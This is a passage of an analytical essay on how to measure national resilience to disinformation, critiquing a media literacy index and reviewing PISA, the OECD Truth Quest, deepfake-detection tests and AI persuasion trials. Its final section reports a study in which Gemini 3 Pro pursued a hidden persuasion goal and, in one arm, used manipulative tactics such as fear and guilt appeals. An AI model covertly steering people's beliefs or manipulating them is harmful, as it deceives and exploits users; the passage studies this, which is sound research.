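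The OECD also urges caution with the 2022 results of several countries that missed one or more of its sampling standards. These include Denmark, Ireland and the Netherlands, three of the four countries tied for first place in the index. Ukraine's results cover 18 of its 27 regions.

In September 2026, eight months after the index appeared, the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* made the index's reading scores out of date. The average for 35 OECD countries had fallen by 14 points since 2022, and about 20 points correspond to a year of schooling. Latvia lost 45 points, Denmark 29 and the Netherlands 18. The United Kingdom's score did not change, and Montenegro's rose by 13 points. Montenegro's real improvement will be hard to see in the next edition of the index if the compilers compare the new score with the mistaken 459.

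In the 2026 edition, each PISA reading point adds about 0.13 points to a country's index score. Denmark leads the United Kingdom by almost 9 points in that edition, and the new reading scores alone would cut the lead to about 5. Yet Denmark's adults are almost all the same people as in 2022, and they did not become easier to deceive because a new group of teenagers did worse on a reading test. Part of the fall may also come from differences in which pupils took part, since Denmark and Latvia had the sampling warning in 2022 but not in 2025. A compiler who wants to know how well adults read should use tests of adults, even if fewer countries run them.

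Tertiary enrolment has only 5% of the weight, but its figures are the strangest in the annex. Greece has 167%, which scales to 100, and Luxembourg has 21%, which scales to 0. Luxembourg, one of the richest countries in Europe, therefore ranks below Kosovo, which has a scaled score of 19.

The figures are gross enrolment ratios, meaning the number of students enrolled in higher education in a country, whatever their age, divided by the number of residents in the five-year age group that follows secondary school. The ratio can exceed 100% because a 35-year-old student counts in the numerator but not the denominator. Greek universities long allowed students to stay on the register indefinitely, so the Greek total includes many who stopped attending years ago. Luxembourg has one small university, and most of its young people study in neighbouring countries, which count them as their own students.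 Turkey comes second in the index with 128%, partly because its distance-learning programmes have very large enrolments.

Without this indicator, and with the remaining weights scaled up to 100%, Greece falls from 36.7 points to 33.4 and drops behind Romania and Serbia. Luxembourg rises from 52.3 to 55.0, although that figure still includes Malta's PISA scores. The share of adults who have completed a degree would be a better choice because it covers people of voting age, includes those who studied abroad and came home, and does not rise when students fail to graduate.

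### Press freedom and the judgement of experts

One of the index's two press freedom ratings is *Freedom of the Press*, by the American non-profit Freedom House. infoDOCKET's *Freedom House Releases Freedom of the Press 2017 Report* (2017) shows that the 2017 edition came out on 28 April 2017 and covers 2016. Freedom House then ended the series. The index was published in January 2026, and the Open Society Institute – Sofia dates the index's latest data to June 2025, but this rating, which carries a fifth of the weight, describes the press in 2016.

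North Macedonia shows how much this can matter. It scores 7 out of 100 on the old Freedom House rating, which describes the press under a government that lost power in 2017, and 48 on the current Reporters Without Borders index. If the current index carried the full 40% weight for press freedom, North Macedonia's overall score would rise from 19 to about 27, above Albania, Georgia and Bosnia and Herzegovina. The two organisations use different methods, so the old rating's age may not explain the whole gap. But there is no good argument for keeping a rating that no one will ever update, because part of every country's score then stays fixed whatever happens there.

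Ratings like these depend on expert judgement. Freedom House reviewed its analysts' scores in seven regional meetings with academic advisers and staff, then compared the scores across regions. Such meetings are good at catching one analyst who scores too harshly, but less useful when everyone has become harsher.

In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Andrew Little and Anne Meng compared expert scores for democracy with facts that need little judgement, such as how often ruling parties lose elections. The expert scores showed a worldwide decline over the previous decade, while the facts showed hardly any. Little and Meng suggested that experts might have lowered their scores because they kept hearing that democracy was in decline. Critics, including the researchers who run V-Dem, a large expert survey on democracy, replied that elected leaders often weaken democracy in ways these facts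 don't capture, such as by pressuring judges and broadcasters. They also found little sign that experts had become harsher.

The critics' first point is strong for press freedom, because a minister can pressure an editor by phone without it showing up in any statistics. Little and Meng's worry applies more to trends than to comparisons of countries in a single year, but a resilience index has a similar problem with both. An expert who has just read about a disinformation scandal in Moldova may rate its media lower as a result. The rating then partly reflects the outcome the index is supposed to predict, so the index will seem to predict that outcome better than it does. One safeguard is to have all the experts also rate the same few invented countries, which shows who marks harshly and whether their standards change from year to year.

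### Trust in other people

Lessenski justifies the trust indicator by citing distrust of institutions, mainstream media, politicians and experts. But the indicator measures trust in other people, using a survey question on whether most people can be trusted or one needs to be very careful. The two kinds of trust may be correlated, but people who trust their neighbours can still distrust their government, and the index includes no evidence on how closely the two are related.

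The annex heading for the trust figures describes a scale from 0 to 10, but they run from 2.8 for Albania to 73.9 for Denmark and must be percentages. Ireland and Sweden both have 62.8, Belgium, Estonia and Luxembourg all have 33.9, and three other pairs of countries also have identical figures. The Open Society Institute – Sofia does not mark which figures are its estimates for missing data, but the shared ones look as if they were copied from a similar country. Ireland's trust score adds 8.3 points to its total. With the British figure instead of the Swedish one, Ireland would have about 69 points and would not share first place.

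It isn't clear that more trust should raise the score. Trusting people may be more willing to believe a doctor or a fact-checker, which protects them, but also a stranger who phones about their bank account. Likewise, in experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, people who trusted AI were easier to persuade in either direction.

*The OECD Truth Quest Survey* (Lesher, Pawelec and Fogarassy, 2024) found examples of both effects when it asked adults in 21 countries to judge whether news items were true. People who trusted news on social media a lot got 54% right, against 62% for those who trusted it little or not at all. Distrust also led to errors when the researchers labelled true, human-written statements "Text generated by artificial intelligence". Among people who expected AI to improve their lives, 59% recognised the statement as true, compared with 52% of those who did not expect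 this. The two groups did equally well on the survey as a whole, so the label seems to explain the difference.

Trusting reliable sources more than unreliable ones protects people from manipulation. A compiler could measure this by asking people how much they trust named reliable and unreliable sources and taking the difference, although people would disagree about which sources are reliable. General trust in others is too different from this to justify 10% of the index's weight without evidence that it predicts resistance to manipulation.

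The smallest pillar, e-participation, has a simpler fault, which is that it measures what governments offer rather than how much citizens use it. The United Nations scores the online services through which governments inform and consult citizens, so a government could raise its country's score by adding consultation pages even if nobody read them. Ukraine gets the maximum score, while Belgium gets the same low score as Montenegro.

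### What people say about their own skills

If proxies from existing databases are this weak, the natural alternative is to survey the population. The cheapest surveys ask people to describe their own skills and habits. *Serbia 2025 Media Literacy Index* (Matović, Milojević and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot national index based on telephone interviews with 800 adults. Their answers to 63 questions were converted into a score with three parts: access and use (20%), critical understanding (60%) and participation (20%). The average was 35.9 out of 100, and 61% of people fell into the low or very low categories.

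The part on critical understanding includes a scale for recognising problematic content, which measures how often people say they notice fake news, conspiracy theories and hate speech. People can score higher because they are good at spotting fake news, because they see a lot of it, or because they call every report they dislike fake. Measured media literacy would therefore probably rise if a foreign campaign flooded Serbia with crude forgeries.

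The part on access and use has a similar problem. It gives points for using more kinds of media and for using AI tools, so a person who relies on a manipulative chatbot scores higher than one who avoids it. Matović and colleagues conclude from the low scores that many Serbians have gaps in their knowledge, but the survey did not test whether anyone could tell a true report from a false one. It may well show that few people check sources or take part in public debate online.

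*Building Resilience to Misinformation* (Qian, Shen and colleagues, 2026) directly compares self-rated and tested literacy. It develops the Digital Media and Information Literacy Scale using three samples from the United States and Singapore, 1,498 people in all. On 18 items, people rate their own knowledge and skills. Another 16 items have right and wrong answers and cover digital terms, such as what an algorithm is, and how people produce and distribute news.

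In the second of their two studies, 999 people also judged whether 16 news posts were real or fake, and got 10.25 right on average. Both the objective items and the self-ratings predicted these scores, but the objective items did so much better. People one standard deviation above the average on the objective items judged about one more post correctly, while people equally far above the average in self-rating judged only 0.2 more correctly. The published coefficients look similar, at 0.336 posts for each extra correct answer on the objective items and 0.306 posts for each extra point on the five-point self-rating, because they don't account for how widely people differ on each measure.

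Participants also looked up three obscure facts on the internet, such as the name of Croatia's prime minister. The two kinds of item predicted success on this task about equally well, but neither predicted it strongly. Self-ratings may therefore give a compiler some indication of whether people can find information, but they are a poor measure of whether people can judge it.

People who used more social media platforms rated their own literacy higher but did worse on the objective items. An index based on self-reports could therefore rank a country higher because its people use social media more, even if they know less.

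### Whether a question works the same way in two countries

Before comparing average scores between countries, researchers need to check that the questionnaire works the same way in each. This property is called measurement invariance, and researchers usually test it in three stages. They first check that the same items group together in each country, then that each item is tied equally closely to the underlying skill. The third stage, which matters most for a ranking, checks that people with the same level of skill give the same average answer to each item wherever they live. If Singaporeans rated themselves lower than equally skilled Americans on one item because of how the wording sounds locally, the questionnaire would fail at this stage.

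The self-report items passed all three. Qian and colleagues conclude that the scale works equivalently in the two countries, but they ran this test only on the self-report items. They analyzed the difficulty of the objective items, which predict discernment better, separately. That analysis would not necessarily reveal whether a question about how newsrooms work is harder in Singapore than in the United States for people with the same general ability. The self-report test also cannot detect a habit that affects every answer equally. If Americans rated themselves half a point too high on everything, the items would still fit together in the same way, and the American average would be half a point too high.

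Qian and colleagues had a fairly easy case because they chose two rich countries with good internet access where English is an official or common language, to reduce other differences. An index that covers Albania, Finland and Turkey would need translations into many languages and a new test of equivalence. If some items fail that test, the compiler can drop them. If most fail, she can still follow each country over time but should not rank the countries.

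### Truth Quest

The largest attempt to test adults directly in many countries is the OECD's Truth Quest. In early 2024, 40,765 people completed an online game that looked like a social media feed. Each person saw 28 short items about health, the environment or international affairs and marked each as true or false. The items came from a set of 66. The researchers took 54 of these from fact-checkers' databases and generated the other 12 with GPT-4, then a leading AI model.

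People got 60% right on average, when guessing would give 50%. Finland came first with 66% and Brazil last with 54%. Satire was the easiest kind of false item to recognise (71%), while false claims spread without intent to deceive were the hardest (54%). These results are even stronger evidence against self-report than those from the literacy scale. People who said they were confident of recognising false content got 61% right, and those who were not got 60%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Men, young people and the better educated were more confident. Lesher and colleagues say these results call into question the use of perception surveys on the subject.

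These results would also change how some countries look compared with the Media Literacy Index. Both measures put Finland at or near the top, but Swissinfo reports that Switzerland finished ahead of only Colombia and Brazil in Truth Quest. Among the 18 of the 21 countries that the expanded Media Literacy Index also covers, Switzerland is fifth in that index and last in Truth Quest. Good schools, a free press and high trust evidently don't guarantee that adults can sort true items from false ones, at least in this game.

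The Truth Quest ranking shouldn't be treated as the correct one, though, because the score is the share of all items that a person got right, and most of the items were false. If the five kinds of false content and the true items appeared about equally often, as the description of a balanced set suggests, roughly four items in five were false. Someone who answered "false" every time would then have scored about 80%, far above Finland's score. Finns recognised only 56% of the true items, exactly the international average, so their lead comes entirely from rejecting false ones. Americans recognised 63% of the true items, more than any other country, yet the United States finished in the bottom third. Resilience includes learning from true information, so a compiler should either publish both scores or give the two kinds of item equal weight, which would narrow the gap between Finland and the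 United States.

To make the items fairer across countries, the researchers removed those about the countries in the survey and about widely known or controversial subjects, including Covid-19 and Russia's war against Ukraine. This stops local knowledge from deciding the result, but it also removes many of the subjects that manipulators choose. The researchers selected the final items partly through a trial in English with Americans, which doesn't show whether an item is equally difficult in Japanese or Polish.

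The sample is another weakness. Polling companies recruited about 2,000 people in most countries from panels that anyone can volunteer to join, and matched them to the population by age, sex, region, education and income. People who join such panels may be more used to judging things on a screen than others of the same age and schooling. Lesher and colleagues argue that an online sample suits a survey about online content. That is reasonable, but older people who are rarely online still vote and answer the telephone.

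Truth Quest provides only limited evidence about how well people recognise AI-generated disinformation. People judged 68% of the GPT-4 items correctly, and recognised 74% of the AI-written disinformation, compared with 64% of the human-written kind. The AI items made different claims from the human-written ones, so they may have been less plausible. Models have also improved greatly since GPT-4. The survey used short texts with ordinary photographs, so it did not test cloned voices or fake video.

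Even so, the game's format is a good starting point. A compiler could use equal numbers of true and false items, check each item's difficulty in each language and draw a random sample from the whole adult population. This would cost far more than downloading PISA scores, but it would at least measure adults' performance.

### The PISA test of media and AI literacy

The OECD is preparing a test of this kind for schools, the Media and Artificial Intelligence Literacy (MAIL) assessment in PISA 2029. According to Media & Learning's *PISA 2029 to assess students’ Media and AI Literacy*, pupils will have to evaluate what they find in simulated online environments that include social media and generative AI tools. The test should therefore measure their performance instead of their confidence.

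In 2026 the OECD published a first draft of the framework, which sets out what the test will cover. Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues wrote the draft, *Navigating an Evolving Digital World* (2026), with outside experts including Jon Roozenbeek, a misinformation researcher at Cambridge. Media & Learning's *OECD releases first draft of the PISA 2029 MAIL Assessment Framework* explains that the aim is to find out whether young people can engage with media platforms and AI proactively, critically and responsibly. The Australian Council for Educational Research (ACER) has won the contract to develop and run PISA 2029 in more than 90 countries and economies.

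That coverage would be far wider than Truth Quest's, and MAIL scores would be a more relevant indicator than PISA reading. Some education researchers object that the OECD is making AI literacy a goal for schools before anyone has settled what it is. This also matters for an index, because a single MAIL score could combine skill at using AI tools with the separate skill of resisting manipulation that uses them. A compiler should look for separate results on judging content before using the MAIL score.

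She will also have to wait for the next results. PISA is moving from a three-year to a four-year cycle, K-12 Dive reports, so they will appear in late 2030 if the OECD takes as long to publish them as it did for PISA 2025. The pupils will be 15 when they take the test, so most will not be able to vote until 2032.

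## Testing whether people can tell synthetic media from real

An index compiler can already show adults a mix of recorded and AI-generated clips and ask which are which, without waiting for the PISA test of media and AI literacy. This tests only one part of discernment.

In *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), Xue, Qian and colleagues recruited 973 American adults, with quotas for age, gender and race, and showed each of them 18 silent videos of everyday scenes. Nine were human-made and nine came from the generators Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. The researchers paired each generated video with a real one on the same topic, so that the topic would not reveal the answer, and nobody saw both. They had first tried out 58 videos on another 100 people. To help choose the final 42, they used a Rasch model, which estimates each video's difficulty and each person's ability on a single scale.

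People classified 62.5% of the videos correctly, when guessing would give 50%. On average they had expected to get 62% right, but this was close to their actual score only because overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. The lowest-scoring quarter expected 59% and got 45%, while the highest-scoring quarter expected 64% and got 82%.

### Why detected fakes are not enough

A compiler who gives this test in thirty countries will have two results for each country, the share of fakes that people recognise as fake and the share of real clips that they recognise as real. If she publishes only the first, people who call everything fake will get a perfect score, which is a more extreme form of the problem with Truth Quest's scoring.

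This choice can change how real countries rank. In the summer of 2022, Frank, Herbert and colleagues played 15 human and 15 computer-generated voice clips to adults in three countries for *A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries* (2023). The table counts every clip that people did not rate as human, including those they were unsure about.

| Country | Fake clips doubted | Real clips doubted | Overall accuracy |
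|---|---|---|---|
| China | 45% | 42% | 52% |
| Germany | 41% | 23% | 59% |
| United States | 28% | 26% | 51% |

Chinese participants identified the largest share of fakes, but they also doubted nearly as many real clips, so they did little better than guessing. Only the Germans clearly did better, and even their result may not reflect skill, because Frank and colleagues thought the German fakes sounded more robotic and noisier than the others. A compiler who tests voices in many languages needs fakes of similar quality in each, because otherwise the ranking will reflect differences between the speech generators rather than between the listeners.

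A public information campaign could also raise the share of detected fakes without making people better at telling real from fake. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, taught 524 people to look for flaws in AI-generated faces and tested each person on one of five image generators. After general training, people caught more fakes in four of the five groups, but they also rejected more real photographs in three of the five. In the group that saw faces from Stable Diffusion 3.5, overall accuracy on single images fell from 88% to 81%. Training tailored to one generator did not have this drawback. Warnings might also lead people to call more authentic clips fake without helping them spot deepfakes, according to *What I See is What I Hear* (2026).

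### Separating sensitivity from bias

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people make uncertain judgements, separates the ability to tell two things apart from the tendency to favour one answer. It assumes that every clip seems fake to some degree, which varies among both real and fake clips but is higher on average for fakes. It also assumes that a person says "fake" whenever a clip seems fake enough to pass their personal threshold. Calling a fake clip fake is a hit, and calling a real clip fake is a false alarm.

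Two formulas turn these rates into measures of sensitivity (d′, pronounced "d-prime") and bias (c):

**d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)**

**c = −0.5 × [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]**

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Sensitivity (d′) is then the distance between the average fake and the average real clip, as people perceive them. It is 0 for someone who calls real and fake clips fake equally often. Bias is 0 when the threshold for calling a clip fake lies halfway between the two averages. It is negative for people who readily call clips fake and positive for people who readily accept them as real. In the voice test, the Germans had a d′ of 0.51, the Chinese 0.08 and the Americans 0.04.

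Plain accuracy on a test with equal numbers of real and fake clips also does not reward blanket suspicion, but it mixes ability with bias. Someone with a d′ of 1 and no bias gets 69% right, but the same person with a very suspicious threshold (c = −1) gets 62%. Two countries with different habits of trust could therefore differ in accuracy even if their people are equally able to tell the clips apart.

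The formulas fail for anyone with a perfect score, because z(100%) is infinite. Xue and colleagues used a standard correction that adds half a hit and half a false alarm to each person's counts, and one to the number of clips of each kind. With nine real and nine fake videos, this makes the highest possible d′ 3.29. The average d′ was 0.66, and the average bias was close to zero.

### Whether people have become more suspicious

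*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) reports the largest listening test so far. The test repeated an online game from *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes* (Müller, Pizzi and Williams, 2021), in which players hear one English clip at a time, decide whether it is real, and then see the right answer. The last three rows of the table are calculated from the published rates.

| | 2021 | 2026 |
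|---|---|---|
| Players | 472 | 1,768 |
| Judgements | 14,912 | 35,532 |
| Systems that made the fakes | 13 | 138 |
| Fakes recognised (hits) | 72.9% | 71.2% |
| Real speech recognised | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| False alarms | 27.3% | 35.9% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.21 | 0.92 |
| Bias (c) | 0.00 | −0.10 |

For 2026, z(71.2%) is 0.56 and z(35.9%) is −0.36. Their difference, d′, is 0.92, and minus half their sum, c, is −0.10. An index that counted only detected fakes would have shown almost no change over this period.

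The fall in d′ suggests that people have become worse at hearing the flaws in synthetic speech and have also come to distrust real speech. Müller and Choong conclude that only the second has happened. Players in 2026 were worse at telling the two kinds of clip apart, and the hit rate held up partly because they said "fake" more often. With the same sensitivity and no bias, they would have caught about 68% of the fakes. The hit rate also varied between systems. Players recognised 65.4% of the fakes from commercial services and from systems built like language models, the kinds a fraudster is most likely to use, compared with 74.9% of those from older designs.

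It is less clear that the public has become more suspicious. The players chose to take part and were mostly young, and some may have played in both years. The real clips changed as well as the fakes, coming from one collection in 2021 and three others in 2026. Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Seeing Believing?* that a simple ghosting filter made a genuine educational video less credible to viewers, so a noisier set of real recordings might produce more false alarms without any change in the listeners.

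Players also had less practice in 2026, averaging 20 clips each compared with 32 in 2021. In the 2026 game, accuracy was 67% in a player's first five rounds and 71% among those who had played more than 15. Finally, the published averages for 2026 (68.7% overall, 64.1% on real clips and 71.2% on fakes) are consistent only if about 65% of the clips were fake, although half were supposed to be. Because the game revealed the answer every time, players may have learned that "fake" was the safer guess.

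Other tests show no consistent lean in either direction. Participants in all three countries Frank studied mostly rated clips as human, while Xue's participants showed no clear lean. Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), in *Synthetic Realities*, report that their 87 participants tended to assume videos were synthetic. A compiler who wants to track trust in genuine recordings should use a random sample and balanced items, both of which Truth Quest lacked, and not reveal the answers.

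### How a set of fakes ages

In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) show how much a test score depends on which fakes the test uses. They built a collection of five-second videos of people speaking in public, 271 of them real and 2,420 made with seven recent video generators. An estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, completed 232 sessions. Each session mixed five real and five fake clips, all silent, from this collection and from each of two others, CelebDF++ and DeepSpeak v2, whose fakes rely mainly on earlier techniques such as face swapping.

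| Collection | Fakes recognised | Real videos recognised | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebDF++ | 74.5% | 75.5% | 1.35 |
| DeepSpeak v2 | 69.8% | 72.8% | 1.13 |
| DF26 | 52.6% | 76.0% | 0.77 |

The same people judged all three collections in one sitting, so the difference comes from the videos. If a compiler had used CelebDF++ for one edition of an index and DF26 for the next, measured sensitivity would have fallen by over 40% even though nobody's ability had changed.

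The paper's subtitle, "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore", goes too far. The volunteers recognised 52.6% of the fakes and mistook only 24% of the real videos for fakes. If they had been guessing, the two rates would have been about equal. Shykula and colleagues make the same point about one generator, LTX 2.3, when it worked from a still image. People recognised 25.2% of those fakes, about the rate expected if the videos were indistinguishable from real ones. The fakes from Grok Imagine 1.0 and Wan 2.6 were the easiest to spot, and people recognised about three-quarters of them.

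The bias measure, c, can change even when people's willingness to call a real video fake does not. Volunteers were about equally willing to do so on CelebDF++ and DF26, but c was 0.02 on the first and 0.32 on the second, which makes them look more trusting on DF26. This happens because c is measured from the midpoint between real and fake clips, which moves when the fakes become more convincing. A compiler should therefore publish the false alarm rate next to c. In the audio game c fell, which better fakes alone cannot explain, though different real clips or a larger share of fakes could.

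Test sets also go out of date quickly. The commercial videos in DF26 date from March 2026, six months before the paper appeared, and Xue's participants watched their videos a year before publication. Newer fakes are not always harder to spot, however, so a compiler cannot assume that difficulty rises by a fixed amount each year. Guo and colleagues found that, before any training, people did much better on faces from OpenAI's GPT-5 interface (2025) than on faces from StyleGAN2 (2020), apparently because the newer faces looked too perfect.

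The choice of individual items can affect accuracy even more than the year. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, chose difficult images and recorded 54% accuracy. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026), 1,664 people averaged 85% accuracy on real and AI-generated portraits. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), accuracy ranged from 32% to 99% across individual AI images and from 28% to 92% across individual photographs. Either of the first two results could be reported as showing what people can or can't detect, but neither is much evidence about a country.

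### Linking one edition to the next

If the compiler never changes the clips, the index will eventually measure how well people recognise fakes that nobody uses any more. If she replaces them all, she can't tell whether a change in the score comes from the people or the clips. She can avoid both problems by replacing most of the clips in each edition and keeping the rest, which is also how international school tests compare results over time.

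Suppose a country has a d′ of 1.2 in 2027. Two years later, its people score 1.2 on the clips kept from 2027 and 0.8 on the new ones. Their skill has not changed, and they score lower on the new clips because the new fakes are harder. If they had scored 1.0 on the old clips and 0.8 on the new ones, half of the fall from 1.2 to 0.8 would be due to a decline in their skill. The compiler should publish both results, because the score on new clips shows how well people cope with current fakes and the score on old clips shows whether they are improving. She should carry over real clips as well as fakes. With real clips in common, Müller and Choong could have checked whether players had become more suspicious of the same recordings.

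The common clips are useful only if people have not seen them before. In *Fooling the Mind Twice*, Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) had 110 people judge 40 videos from each of two collections, told them the right answer after each one, and then showed them the same videos again. Accuracy rose from 63.3% to 68.0% on one collection and from 59.5% to 68.2% on the other. If a country's broadcasters or teachers got hold of the common clips, its score could rise similarly without any improvement in general skill. The compiler should therefore keep the clips secret, test new people each time and give no feedback. People also changed their answers on about 30% of the videos, sometimes from right to wrong, so a test of only a few clips would measure a person's skill poorly.

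The answer format also has to stay the same. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), reviewers could answer "uncertain", which did not count as correct. They correctly identified 60.3% of generated videos and 71.9% of real ones. These figures can't be compared with results from a test that forces a choice, and people in some countries may be more willing than others to admit doubt.

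### Whether unaided detection is still worth indexing

If people everywhere did no better than guessing, d′ would be near zero in every country and a ranking would be mostly noise. Judging by the spread of individual scores in Xue's test, a sample of 1,000 people gives a country's average d′ a margin of error of about 0.05, not counting error from the choice of clips. That is precise enough to separate a country at 0.9 from one at 0.6, but not to rank thirty countries all between 0 and 0.1.

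The recent average d′ values of 0.66 and 0.77 for video and 0.92 for speech are still well above zero, so the test is worth including for now. Its weight should be small, and the compiler should state in advance the level of d′ at which she will drop it. Results for the hardest generator in DF26 suggest that d′ could fall to that level soon.

A good score shows only how well people judge a clip in isolation. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) points out that most voice tests use short, neutral clips, whereas a phone scammer adds urgency and claims authority. Context can also help people judge. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, Chen and Goh (2026) showed 195 young adults videos of public figures, with sound, and asked what they had relied on to judge them. Those who combined several kinds of clue, including what they knew about the person or event, tended to do better on real videos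 but not on deepfakes. Some of the groups compared were very small.

### Testing what people do about a doubtful message

A person who can't tell that a voice is synthetic can still hang up and ring the supposed caller on a number she already has. This works however good the imitation is, so a test of such habits should stay valid longer than a test of whether people can see or hear that something is fake. An indicator could measure whether people confirm payment requests through another channel, use provenance labels and check sources.

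Payment requests are the easiest to score because they have a clear right answer, and the losses can be large. Müller and Choong mention a fraud in which a deepfake video call cost a company $25 million. In interviews for *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults* (2025), many older people said they would check a suspicious message by contacting a relative directly, and some suggested asking a question that only the family could answer. *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026) describes a family that adopted code words after a neighbour lost $15,000 to a fake emergency call. But people use these defences only once they are suspicious, and better fakes raise less suspicion. A rule of checking every urgent request for money avoids this problem.

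The caller's behaviour can also raise suspicion. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) proposes judging the whole conversation as well as the recording. In its invented example, a man posing as a chief executive asks an employee for a wire transfer, wants to skip the usual approval and refuses her request to check with the finance director. His refusal is a warning sign even if the faked face and voice are perfect.

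A compiler could ask volunteers to agree to receive a simulated request sometime in the next few months, with money provided for the test. Half of the requests would be genuine. She would record how many people checked through a channel they already trusted, how many paid the impostor and how many refused a genuine request. The last figure matters because blanket suspicion can also do harm. Some of the older people who ignored all unknown callers had missed important information such as urgent medical notifications. The test would cost more than an online quiz, and people who know it is coming may be more careful than usual.

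*Stress Testing Social Media Authentication Ceremonies of End-to-End Encrypted Messaging* (2026) tested a similar habit in 30 people, who had to confirm a contact's identity by looking at linked social media profiles, some genuine and some counterfeit. Many accepted the counterfeits, partly because most participants relied on the profile picture in the messaging app, which an attacker can copy. An indicator should therefore count only checks that the attacker can't easily control, because counting every check would give credit for comparing one forgery with another.

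Provenance labels are harder to use. The main system, Content Credentials, attaches a signed record of where a file came from and how it was edited. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the system is optional, and that screenshots and most uploads strip the record out. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) says missing credentials "leave origin unresolved". Even when the record is valid, *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) notes that the system's designers did not intend it to determine authenticity, though some of its advocates have overstated what it can do.

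A survey of how many people use such labels would partly measure which platforms they use. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) gives examples in which LinkedIn displayed the credentials symbol on a test image automatically, while Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube showed a label only if the person posting the image had opted in. Viewers then had to click for details. A better test would show people files with and without credentials and ask what they can conclude from each. It should deduct as many marks for treating missing credentials as proof of forgery as for treating valid credentials as proof that the scene is true.

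Someone who sees a political video usually has nobody to ring to check it, so the equivalent habit is to look for the original source or another report of the event. A compiler could let one group search the internet during the test and compare its d′ with that of a group that could not. The gain from searching would depend on what people can find, and it might be small in a country with few independent news outlets, even for someone who searches well.

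## Measuring susceptibility to AI persuasion in many countries

People who can spot every cloned voice can still be talked into a false belief by a chatbot they know is a chatbot. To measure this susceptibility, researchers have to let people talk to a persuasive chatbot and see how much their beliefs change. Two teams have each done this in three countries. Neither team ranked the countries, but index compilers can learn from both studies what a national test would need.

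### The test step by step

A test for an index would run the same way in every country:

1. The compiler draws adults at random from a population register or a list of addresses, and lends a tablet to anyone without internet access.
2. People rate their agreement with several factual claims from 0 to 100. Other questions surround the claims so that the target does not stand out.
3. A computer randomly assigns each person to a chatbot that argues for a false claim or to the same chatbot on a neutral subject, such as cooking. A third group can talk to a chatbot that argues honestly for a true claim.
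4. People rate the claims again and make a choice with something at stake, such as whether to give part of their payment to a cause the chatbot recommended.
5. The researchers explain what the chatbot was doing and correct anything false it said.
6. Some weeks later, people rate the claims once more.

The country's result is the average shift in the persuaded group minus the average shift in the neutral group. If agreement with a false claim rises from 40 to 49 in the persuaded group and from 40 to 41 in the neutral group, which chats about cooking, the effect is 8 points. Without the neutral group, the compiler would count the extra point as persuasion, even though it may come from that week's news or from answering the same question twice.

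The first step is to recruit a representative sample, and it is the step researchers most often skip, because online panels are cheaper. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, used representative American samples in two trials and found effects that lasted a month. The choice of sample matters because some people are easier to persuade than others. In exploratory analyses, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, found that older Poles were persuaded less than younger ones, and that Canadians who trusted AI were persuaded more than those who did not. A panel full of young people who trust AI would therefore make a country look easier to manipulate than it is.

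The test measures only susceptibility. Anyone compiling an index needs separate figures for exposure, because eight weeks of covert persuasion in the stealth persuasion field experiment moved people only about a tenth as much as one open conversation.

### The DeepMind study in the UK, the US and India

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) came closest to this design. The Google DeepMind team ran nine experiments on public policy, investing and food supplements with 10,101 people (3,590 in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India). People gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100, then either read slanted information cards or exchanged at least five messages with the model Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them to one side. The researchers also instructed the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear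 or guilt, with one AI group and not to deceive the other.

The table shows how many people switched to the side that the cards or the model argued for, out of those who started on the other side.

| Task | Slanted cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investing | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The control group read slanted cards, so these figures measure how much a conversation adds to one-sided reading, which is less than the full effect of talking to the model. The cards probably also explain part of the weak result for supplements, because the supplement cards looked like reviews from other users and changed more minds than the cards in the other two tasks.

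In the policy experiments, the model used at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3% of its replies when told to and in 8.8% when not, but it was about equally persuasive either way on all four outcomes that Akbulut and colleagues measured. In the other two tasks, the instruction to manipulate made a significant difference on three of eight outcomes, increasing persuasion each time. People were persuaded less in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more where it maligned some group or cast doubt on the people and institutions around them. These are only correlations, and the model may have turned to fear when someone was already resisting. But they are enough to show that a compiler can't estimate how much people will be persuaded by counting the manipulative messages they receive.

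Akbulut and colleagues compared India, the UK and the US on the same four outcomes: strengthening a view, changing sides, agreeing to an action such as signing a petition, and giving up money. India differed significantly from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. The UK and the US differed from each other in only 5 of the 12 comparisons listed in the appendix.

In the policy and supplement tasks, Indians were less likely than Britons and Americans to strengthen their view, but more likely to agree to an action and to give up money. India would therefore look more resilient than the other two countries in an index of beliefs, but less resilient in an index of behaviour. In the policy task, Americans were more likely than Britons both to strengthen their views and to donate.

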